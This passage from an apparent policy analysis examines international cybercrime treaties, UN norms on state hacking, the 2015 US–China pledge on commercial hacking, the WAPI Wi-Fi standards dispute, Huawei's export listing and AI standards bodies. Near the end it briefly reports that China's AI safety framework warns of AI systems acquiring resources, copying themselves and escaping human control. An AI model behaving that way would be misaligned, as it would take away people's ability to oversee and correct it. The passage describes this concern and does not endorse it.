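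The result, the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. Members must outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations. Countries that helped negotiate the treaty could simply sign and ratify it. Any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), although the organisation describes the treaty as open to any country ready to carry it out.

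### Objections to the authors and objections to the text

Russia was present at the negotiations but objected to Article 32, which it called a threat to its sovereignty. The article lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. For example, if a suspect in Paris kept emails on a server in Moscow and agreed to open them, French police could read them without telling the Russian authorities.

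Alexander Seger, a former Council of Europe official who ran the treaty committee's secretariat, doubts that this was Russia's real reason. He points out in Just Security that ministers from the G8, which included Russia, had agreed on such a rule in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia wanted control over information and had little interest in helping foreign police. Seger spent years promoting the treaty and may not be neutral, but the G8 agreement does weaken Russia's explanation. Russia has nonetheless continued to object to direct access. An official Russian text published by its embassy in Bangladesh describes a draft law to stop Russian internet providers from handing over data in response to requests sent to them directly from abroad.

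India complained repeatedly that developing countries had little part in drafting the Budapest Convention. That was true, but Internet Democracy Project's *India and the Budapest Convention* notes that in 2012 India joined a Council of Europe tax treaty it had not negotiated either. India also disliked Article 32 and thought the convention did not firmly oblige members to help one another. Indian negotiators might have pressed for stronger duties had they helped draft the treaty, but an invitation to join after it was finished would not have changed its text.

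Brazil's public objection was mainly to who had written the treaty. According to EU Cyber Direct, it argued that the treaty was biased towards the West and that Brazil had not helped to draft it. Yet Brazil began joining in December 2019 and acceded in November 2022, although the original text had not changed. It evidently decided that access to foreign evidence mattered more than its objection. China did not seek to join and, like Russia, argued that the treaty served Western interests, whatever the merits of its provisions.

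### Russia gets a treaty, but a different one

Russia lobbied for a UN cybercrime treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010. Other governments agreed only to a group of experts, which met seven times over the next decade without agreeing that a treaty was needed. Russia then went to the General Assembly, which voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations in December 2019. The proposal needed only a majority of votes cast, so it passed with the support of fewer than half of the UN's 193 members.

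The United States and its allies had opposed the talks but decided to take part. Russia's draft would have covered a wide range of acts involving technology, including "extremist" activity and the use of data to mislead people. Most of Russia's proposals failed. On the last day of negotiations Iran, with Russian support, tried unsuccessfully to remove human rights safeguards. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

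Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026), in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, describe the outcome as a procedural victory for Moscow but a substantive disappointment. They note that the text largely follows the Budapest Convention but leaves out the provisions Russia disliked most. The treaty has no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32, which Russia had objected to, but it also lacks the controls on speech that Russia had wanted to add.

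| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | 82 parties in June 2026 | 96 signatories and 3 ratifications in early December 2026; takes effect after 40 ratifications |
| **Who may join** | Council of Europe members and states that helped to negotiate it; others by invitation | Any state |
| **Main offences** | Illegal access, interference with data and systems, fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | Much the same, without copyright but with grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
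| **Help with electronic evidence** | Any crime | The treaty's own offences, and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| **Police access to data abroad without asking the other state** | Yes, with consent from someone entitled to disclose the data | No provision |

Russia, China and Brazil signed the UN cybercrime treaty in Hanoi, and India followed in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. Qatar says it is not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because they conflict with Islamic law and its own laws and values. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. The figures for the treaty come from *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention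 Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

The United States has not signed, which matters more than the slow pace of ratification. Companies under American jurisdiction hold much of the electronic evidence that foreign police want, and the Budapest Convention already gives its members a way to request it. Seger says interest in Budapest surged during the UN negotiations. The number of parties rose from 66 at the end of 2021 to 82 in June 2026, or about 3.6 a year, hardly faster than the average of 3.3 over the treaty's first 20 years. But at least eight countries joined in 2024, as the UN talks were finishing, so the Russian project did not draw members away from Budapest.

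### The human rights dispute

Both treaties require safeguards for police powers but leave each country to apply them through its own law. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) found in *From Budapest to Hanoi* that the protections in the UN text go beyond those in earlier UN crime treaties, and that many governments consider them at least as good as Budapest's. A member may refuse to help if it believes a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

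Human rights groups and technology companies are still worried. If a government punishes insults to its president with up to five years in prison, the offence counts as a serious crime under the UN treaty, so that country's police could ask another member for a critic's emails. The other government could refuse on political grounds or because it has no such crime itself. But an ally with similar laws might prefer to help, and the critic would have little protection. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government can also bring an offence within the treaty by raising the maximum penalty to four years.

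Budapest's rules on evidence are broader still, since they cover any crime. The two treaties differ largely in their membership and oversight. Many of Budapest's members are democracies, and it has a committee of its parties and two decades of agreed interpretation. Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, accepts that the two treaties are similar in substance but thinks the procedural differences could be decisive. Burrows (2025), in *In Defense of the UN Cybercrime Convention*, summarises Fidler's criticism as a claim that the UN treaty functions as a worldwide agreement on legal assistance, and disputes that criticism.

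Security researchers also worry that they could be prosecuted. They break into systems to find faults before criminals do, and the treaty acknowledges the value of this work without clearly exempting them. More than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, warned that governments could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad, according to CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process*.

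Russia can try again to widen the treaty, because the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol that may add offences. A UN meeting will consider the protocol in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia's proposal covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content", and China's would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. The European Union wants evidence of a gap in the law before anyone adds an offence, and Britain wants proof that no other agreement already fills the gap.

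Russia's opponents have some protection because the treaty must have 60 parties before the parties can adopt a protocol. But governments have failed to agree on outside groups' role in the parties' meetings. If the rules exclude those groups, they will find it harder to document abuses. Western governments accepted this risk when they joined the negotiations. They gave Russia's project more legitimacy, and in return they kept most of the offences Russia proposed out of the text. If they had not joined, Russia would still have had enough votes to start the talks, and it would probably have had more control over the text.

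### Rules for governments that hack

The UN cybercrime treaty deals with criminals. Separate UN talks, which began with a Russian resolution in 1998, concern what governments may do to one another's computers. Russia wanted a binding treaty. Most other governments thought existing international law was enough, and some suspected that Russia wanted to restrict online speech and limit America's technical lead.

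The UN assigned the subject to small groups of government experts, who had to agree unanimously. The first group, in 2004 and 2005, reached no agreement. A later one agreed in 2013 that international law applies online, and in 2015 experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour. Under these norms, states should not, among other things, deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms.

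The next group had 25 experts and met in private, but its talks ended without agreement in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to spell out how the right of self-defence, countermeasures against unlawful acts and the laws of war applied online. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China reportedly opposed the passage too.

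In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, while the United States proposed another group of 25 experts. The General Assembly approved both, Russia's by 119 votes to 46 and America's by 138 to 12. At least 64 countries must have voted for both, since the winning totals add up to 257 and the UN has 193 members. Many governments apparently did not want to choose between the great powers, and some simply wanted a seat. The five expert groups up to 2017 had 90 places. The Security Council's five permanent members took one in each, so at most 70 countries had taken part.

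Russia's resolution also altered the list of norms. It said that accusations against states should be substantiated, which is reasonable but also useful to a government regularly accused of hacking. Opening the talks did not weaken what the experts had written, although these changes suggested it might. In March 2021 the open group endorsed the 2015 norms by consensus, and two months later the expert group agreed on more detailed guidance for following them.

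A second open group met from 2021 to 2025. It created eight confidence-building measures and a directory of contacts from more than 115 states, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). In July 2025 its members agreed to replace these temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The forum first met in March 2026 to organise its work and planned its first full session for July. Its specialist groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

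### Did opening the talks weaken the norms?

The open talks kept the wording of the norms, and more governments endorsed it. Governments that had never taken part in the expert talks could no longer say that others had written the rules without them, because they had endorsed the rules in a forum where they could have objected. The open talks also gave poorer countries more chances to ask for the training and equipment they need to investigate an attack or warn a neighbour about one.

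The main drawback of openness was what the group could not add. According to Pavlova and colleagues, China had a paragraph on states' responsibility for hackers operating on their behalf removed from the 2025 report. The paragraph would have made it harder for a government to use criminals and then deny responsibility. But China could have blocked the same paragraph in an expert group, where it also had a seat and a veto, so the consensus rule did more harm here than the number of countries taking part. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) questions whether governments gave up too much to reach agreement.

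Wider support has not produced compliance. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on the norms, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. Russia had an expert in the group that wrote the norm against damaging infrastructure. Moscow now argues that voluntary norms are too weak and states need a binding treaty, but a government willing to ignore a norm it helped write may well ignore a treaty too. The permanent forum lets Russia keep arguing for a treaty, but victims can also use it to regularly confront Russia in front of the countries whose votes it needs.

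### Obama, Xi and commercial theft

In Washington on 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline. Two months later, the G20 leaders endorsed the same principle against stealing business secrets.

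The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier that year American officials had discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had stolen background files on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. A government could still do this without breaking the promise. It could even steal the design of a jet engine for its air force, as long as it did not mean to help a company that made airliners. Kimmel considers the promise unenforceable because it depended on each side's intentions, which neither trusted the other to judge.

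Commercial break-ins did fall. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that the rate of intrusions had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it.

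One explanation for the decline is American pressure. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 it prepared sanctions that would have spoiled Xi's visit. On this view, the pledge recorded a retreat China had already begun. Another explanation is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit. This fits the early start of the decline, and both causes could easily have contributed.

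Much of the theft may also have continued where FireEye could not see it. Work moved from military units to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally more careful. Counting break-ins can also mislead. One group, APT10, broke into companies that ran computer systems for other businesses and used that access to reach those companies' clients. If hackers reach ten manufacturers through one such contractor instead of breaking into each separately, the number of initial break-ins falls by 90%, even though all ten are still hacked.

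FireEye's figures therefore can't show how much the pledge itself achieved. A better test would compare American companies with similar ones in countries that had no such agreement with China. If theft fell equally in both groups, Chinese military reform would be the more likely cause, but if it fell only in the United States, the more likely cause would be pressure or the pledge.

The two governments reaffirmed the promise in October 2017, but it was already failing. A month later American prosecutors charged three Chinese hackers with stealing from companies including Siemens, in intrusions that had continued after the pledge. The trade war began in 2018, giving Beijing less reason to protect a worsening relationship. That December the United States charged two alleged members of APT10 with working for Chinese intelligence. Washington and London accused China of breaking its commitments,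 which China denied.

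## Wi-Fi and 5G standards: China, Huawei and the committees

Engineers from rival countries usually write standards for phones and wireless networks on the same committees. In 2006 China tried and failed to make its own Wi-Fi security system an international standard, and accused the Americans of cheating. After the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could legally say, and they went quiet in meetings where Huawei's representatives kept talking.

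### How a standard gets made

A technical standard is a specification that lets different companies' products work together. Two linked bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish many of the best-known standards. Each member is a national body with one vote. A government agency casts China's vote in ISO, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, casts the US vote.

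The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association incorporated in New York, writes the Wi-Fi standards. Individuals vote in its Wi-Fi group and earn that right by attending regularly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that a disproportionate share of IEEE's participants are based in the United States. Mobile network standards come from a third system, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which companies take part directly. Its members try to reach consensus, but if they vote, a proposal needs 71% of the votes, so a bloc with 30% can stop it.

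A company with a seat on a standards committee can steer a standard towards methods it has patented, and then everyone who follows the standard needs a licence. International standards also open markets, because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on them where they can. Anyone who helps to design an encryption standard could hide a weakness in it. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had done this with a random number generator that ISO had adopted.

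### A Wi-Fi standard with a secret cipher

China had good reason to want better Wi-Fi security. The original 1999 system was easy to break, partly because everyone on a network shared one short key. In August 2001 China's information industry ministry set up a 26-member group to write a replacement. Its members included Huawei, the computer maker Lenovo and state research institutes, according to Gao's *WAPI* (2008). The group's replacement, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), became a national standard in May 2003.

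That November the government announced that from 1 December all wireless network equipment made, imported or sold in China had to use WAPI. WAPI's cipher, the method that scrambles the data, was a state secret that only 11 Chinese companies could use. A foreign manufacturer would have to work through one of them, which might well be a competitor. Three days before the decree, IEEE had offered to build WAPI into its next security standard, 802.11i.

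According to *WAPI*, an industry lobbyist's presentation (Rollins, 2004), American companies had spent the summer of 2003 discussing the problem with Chinese engineers. After the decree, they turned to their government. China postponed the deadline to June 2004, but the American chipmakers Broadcom and Intel made clear that they might not supply WAPI chips. In March, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers, calling the rule a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers.

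China suspended the requirement indefinitely on 21 April 2004. In return, Washington promised to ease some controls on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for better treatment under trade rules. Beijing also had a practical reason to retreat. Only one Chinese company had certified WAPI products by then, so if the deadline had taken effect, Chinese shops would have had almost no wireless equipment they could legally sell. Ministry officials also told Gao that WAPI products were too expensive and didn't work with existing Wi-Fi.

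### The vote of March 2006

China then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard, which would have made it much easier to defend under trade law. The committee was due to consider it alongside 802.11i in Orlando, Florida, in November 2004, but three of China's five experts could not attend because the United States refused them visas. The Chinese standards agency accused the US government of conspiring with IEEE. The refusals may have been ordinary bureaucracy, since Chinese scientists in many fields had trouble getting American visas at the time.

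At the next meeting, in Frankfurt in February 2005, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds. China Daily (2005) reported that delegates had to vote on only the American-backed proposal, and the Chinese delegation walked out. In May, ISO agreed to consider the two proposals together. Chinese and IEEE engineers tried to combine them at a meeting in Beijing in August but failed.

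Both proposals went to a postal ballot that closed on 7 March 2006. By Gao's count, 8 of 30 countries supported WAPI and 24 of 31 supported 802.11i. InformationWeek put support at 22% for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i, and China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gave WAPI 8 votes out of 25. The counts probably differ because they include different members and abstentions. WAPI needed two-thirds, or 20 votes out of 30, so it fell far short by every count.

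China appealed twice, accusing IEEE of conspiracy, insults and intimidation. ISO said it would investigate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006). Some other members agreed that IEEE had lobbied hard during the five-month ballot. When the committee met in Prague in June to review the results, IEEE repeated its offer to combine the two systems, and the Chinese delegation walked out again.

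The complaint about visas was fair, and the one about Frankfurt may have been too. But WAPI needed another 12 votes, and members had objections that fairer meetings would not have removed. WAPI didn't work with the 200 million devices that could already use 802.11i, and members worried that a cipher they couldn't inspect might contain a backdoor. Gao considers WAPI the more advanced technology, which is hard to accept when outsiders had so little chance to test it.

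Each side had also drafted its standard largely without the other. IEEE's meetings were open to Chinese engineers who could get there, while China's group was made up of Chinese institutions that a ministry had chosen. So China was an outsider partly by choice, and to be admitted it had to publish the cipher and make WAPI work alongside Wi-Fi.

### What became of WAPI

WAPI survived in China because the government found other ways to require it. In December 2005 three ministries told public bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology, which was allowed because China had not joined the WTO's agreement on government purchasing. Phones were a larger market. China had never approved a phone that could use Wi-Fi, so foreign manufacturers had to switch the feature off. In 2009 officials began approving such phones, but only if they also supported WAPI. The United States complained in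 formal questions at the WTO that there was no written rule requiring this (*Questions and Comments from the United States to China*, 2009).

A phone with both systems works anywhere, so manufacturers accepted the cost. Companies that sold phones in China had to pay for WAPI even if hardly anyone wanted it. Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, took a licence from Iwncomm, the Chinese company that owned patents on WAPI. Sony used Qualcomm's chips without its own patent licence, and in 2018 a Beijing court upheld damages of about $1.3 million and an order to stop infringing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing High Court upholds China's first-ever SEP injunction in Iwncomm v. Sony*.

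China submitted WAPI to ISO again in 2010 and withdrew it the following year. But in 2021, ISO and IEC added WAPI's cipher, which China had published in 2006, to their standard list of ciphers. Outsiders could examine the cipher by then, so they gave up very little by accepting it.

### How a trade blacklist silenced American engineers

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, after accusing the company of breaking sanctions on Iran. American suppliers then needed a licence to send Huawei any goods, software or technical information covered by the export rules. The listing was meant to deny Huawei technology, not to remove it from standards committees.

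Standards work consists largely of exchanging technical information. The export rules can apply to an email or a conversation, as IEEE (2019) warned its members, and a serious violation can lead to prison. Published information is exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover an unpublished idea that an engineer explains to a colleague. On 22 May the department issued a temporary licence that covered work with Huawei on 5G standards in a "duly recognized" international body. This made matters worse for people working on other standards, because if 5G work needed a licence, theirs presumably did too.

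Companies took the cautious view. Dave and Prentice (2019), in *Top tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei*, reported that Intel, Qualcomm and two other companies had told staff to avoid informal technical conversations with Huawei, although the department had not banned contact. Much of the bargaining over a standard happens in such conversations. More than two dozen American standards groups wrote to the department asking for an exemption. Some had already suspended Huawei, and others had limited it to non-technical business, according to Hill (2019), in *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*. The groups warned that large companies might start rival standards if they were shut out. ANSI told the department that open standards meetings had never needed a licence.

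On 29 May, IEEE confirmed that Huawei employees could no longer review papers for its journals, because reviewers see work that isn't yet public. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publishing arm the next day, as siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported. On 2 June, IEEE readmitted the reviewers, saying that the US government had clarified the rules. The dispute was about journals, but it showed Chinese scientists that an association they had thought of as international had to obey American law.

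### Three attempts to fix the rule

The Commerce Department took five years to undo the effect on standards. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the history in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the rule it issued in July 2024.

| Rule | What American companies could share without a new licence | What was still in doubt |
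|---|---|---|
| **May 2019** | Whatever 5G standards required, with Huawei, in a recognised body | Every other standard, and many industry groups |
| **June 2020** | Low-level technology, with Huawei, in a body that met an official definition | Groups outside the definition, and other listed companies |
| **September 2022** | Low-level technology and software and some encryption, with most listed companies | Hundreds of companies restricted under other provisions, and work on standards already published |
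| **July 2024** | The same items, with any restricted company, if the standard is or will be public | More sensitive technology, which still needs a licence |

Company lawyers noticed a gap in each rule. After the 2022 version, one organisation told the bureau that its legal department would keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Foreign companies with American business worried too. In 2021, the Finnish company Nokia temporarily stopped contributing to the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for mobile networks, because three Chinese members faced American restrictions, according to Light Reading's *O-RAN Alliance made safer for US firms in controversial new rules*.

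By 2024 the bureau had concluded that the danger of American companies giving up their role in standards "far outweighs" the danger of releasing low-level technology. One commenter had also warned that listed companies, if shut out, might not disclose the security flaws they found.

### Did the United States lose influence?

The strongest evidence that excluding Huawei hurt the United States is the bureau's own account, since governments seldom volunteer that their measures backfired. The bureau wrote that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. By May 2020, industry and government sources had told reporters that American engineers were sitting in silence while Huawei gained a stronger voice, as South China Morning Post's *US Commerce Department said to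 be drafting rule* described. At least one organisation, the RISC-V Foundation, which looks after an open chip design, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members feared American trade restrictions.

This evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from companies that wanted looser rules. The bureau received nine relevant comments on its 2022 rule, and it doesn't name a standard that turned out differently because an American stayed silent. Huawei was also strong already. The consultancy Strategy Analytics found that Huawei had contributed more to 5G standards overall than any other company, according to Telecoms Tech News.

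Some of the influence that the Americans gave up probably went to companies from outside both the United States and China. In *Who steps into the void?*, Qingqing Chen followed the proposals of 67 such companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP. Companies with the technical ability to replace Huawei or its American partners became more influential after the sanctions, and so did those that could act as go-betweens. The study doesn't measure how much influence the Americans lost or Huawei gained.

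For example, suppose that Americans make 25 of every 100 proposals, Huawei makes 20 and everyone else makes 55. If the Americans hold back 10 of theirs, their share falls from 25% to about 17%. Huawei's share rises from 20% to 22% and everyone else's from 55% to 61%, even though neither Huawei nor the others make more proposals. A better test would compare how American companies' success changed after May 2019 in working groups where Huawei was active and in groups where it was not.

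There is therefore good evidence that American companies lost some influence, but not that Huawei was the main winner. The loss came as much from uncertainty about the rules as from exclusion. If the department had issued its 2024 rule in May 2019, Huawei would still have lost its American suppliers, but American engineers could have kept debating with it in the standards committees.

### Who writes AI standards

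China and the United States are both full members of SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards, which is run jointly by ISO and IEC. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei. The US standards body ANSI runs its secretariat. China is not, however, a member of the network of AI safety institutes.

The committee has published standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* found in 2024 that most work on AI standards was still general and rarely covered frontier systems. ISO and IEC also work slowly, usually revising a standard only every five years, and they charge for most of their standards. Under the paper's proposal, like-minded countries would set safety thresholds, the United States and China would agree on incident response plans, and everyone would work on ways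 to understand what happens inside a model. The incident response plans would fit well with the alert line that the two presidents have promised.

At home, China's cybersecurity standards committee publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and called for people to keep the final say. But the framework is only guidance, and it mixes loss of control with concerns that foreign governments would not recognise as safety issues. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) points out that it also lists threats to "ideological safety".

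In its standard for generative AI, the same committee tells developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% are "illegal and negative", a category that includes politically unwelcome material. The framework sets no comparable threshold for whether a model can escape its operator's control. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that countries which buy Chinese AI will also adopt Chinese rules, and that American companies would then have to censor their models, build special versions or stay out of those markets. They want Washington to compete for influence in the standards bodies, which they say the Trump administration treats as an obstacle to innovation.

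### Do Chinese delegates vote as the state directs?

In ISO, a government agency casts China's vote by design, but it is only one vote, and in 2006 China persuaded only seven other countries to join it. In 3GPP, each company votes for itself, and the worry is that Beijing could direct dozens of Chinese companies at once. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission report, found that a large role for the state in standards is "the accepted norm in China".

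A dispute over 5G suggests how the pressure can work. In 2016 Lenovo at first supported Qualcomm's preferred error-correction method over Huawei's, so Chinese companies evidently did not all vote on orders. When the Chinese public heard about this in 2018, critics called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder said that Chinese companies should stand together. A manager at another company might well remember this at the next vote, even without an instruction from Beijing.

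Hard evidence of bloc voting is scarce, partly because 3GPP settles most questions without a vote. Chinese companies may also vote alike because they own similar patents, so researchers would need to look at votes where a company's commercial interest conflicted with its country's interest. Contributions are easier to count but not much easier to interpret. Chinese bodies submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, according to the Chinese government. An official who is rewarded for each proposal has a reason to submit weak ones, and Wong and Fedasiuk note a debate over whether such numbers reflect skill or a drive for volume.

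AI companies are also building standards groups. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit for open-source software. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn broad international standards into specific criteria that outside assessors can check. That could give Appia more practical influence than SC 42, because an assessor has to decide what counts as passing. OpenAI names no other members, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer has a say. US export controls may not prevent Chinese developers from taking part. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but if Appia publishes its specifications, the 2024 rule should let American engineers work on them with Z.ai's engineers, as long as they share only low-level technology.
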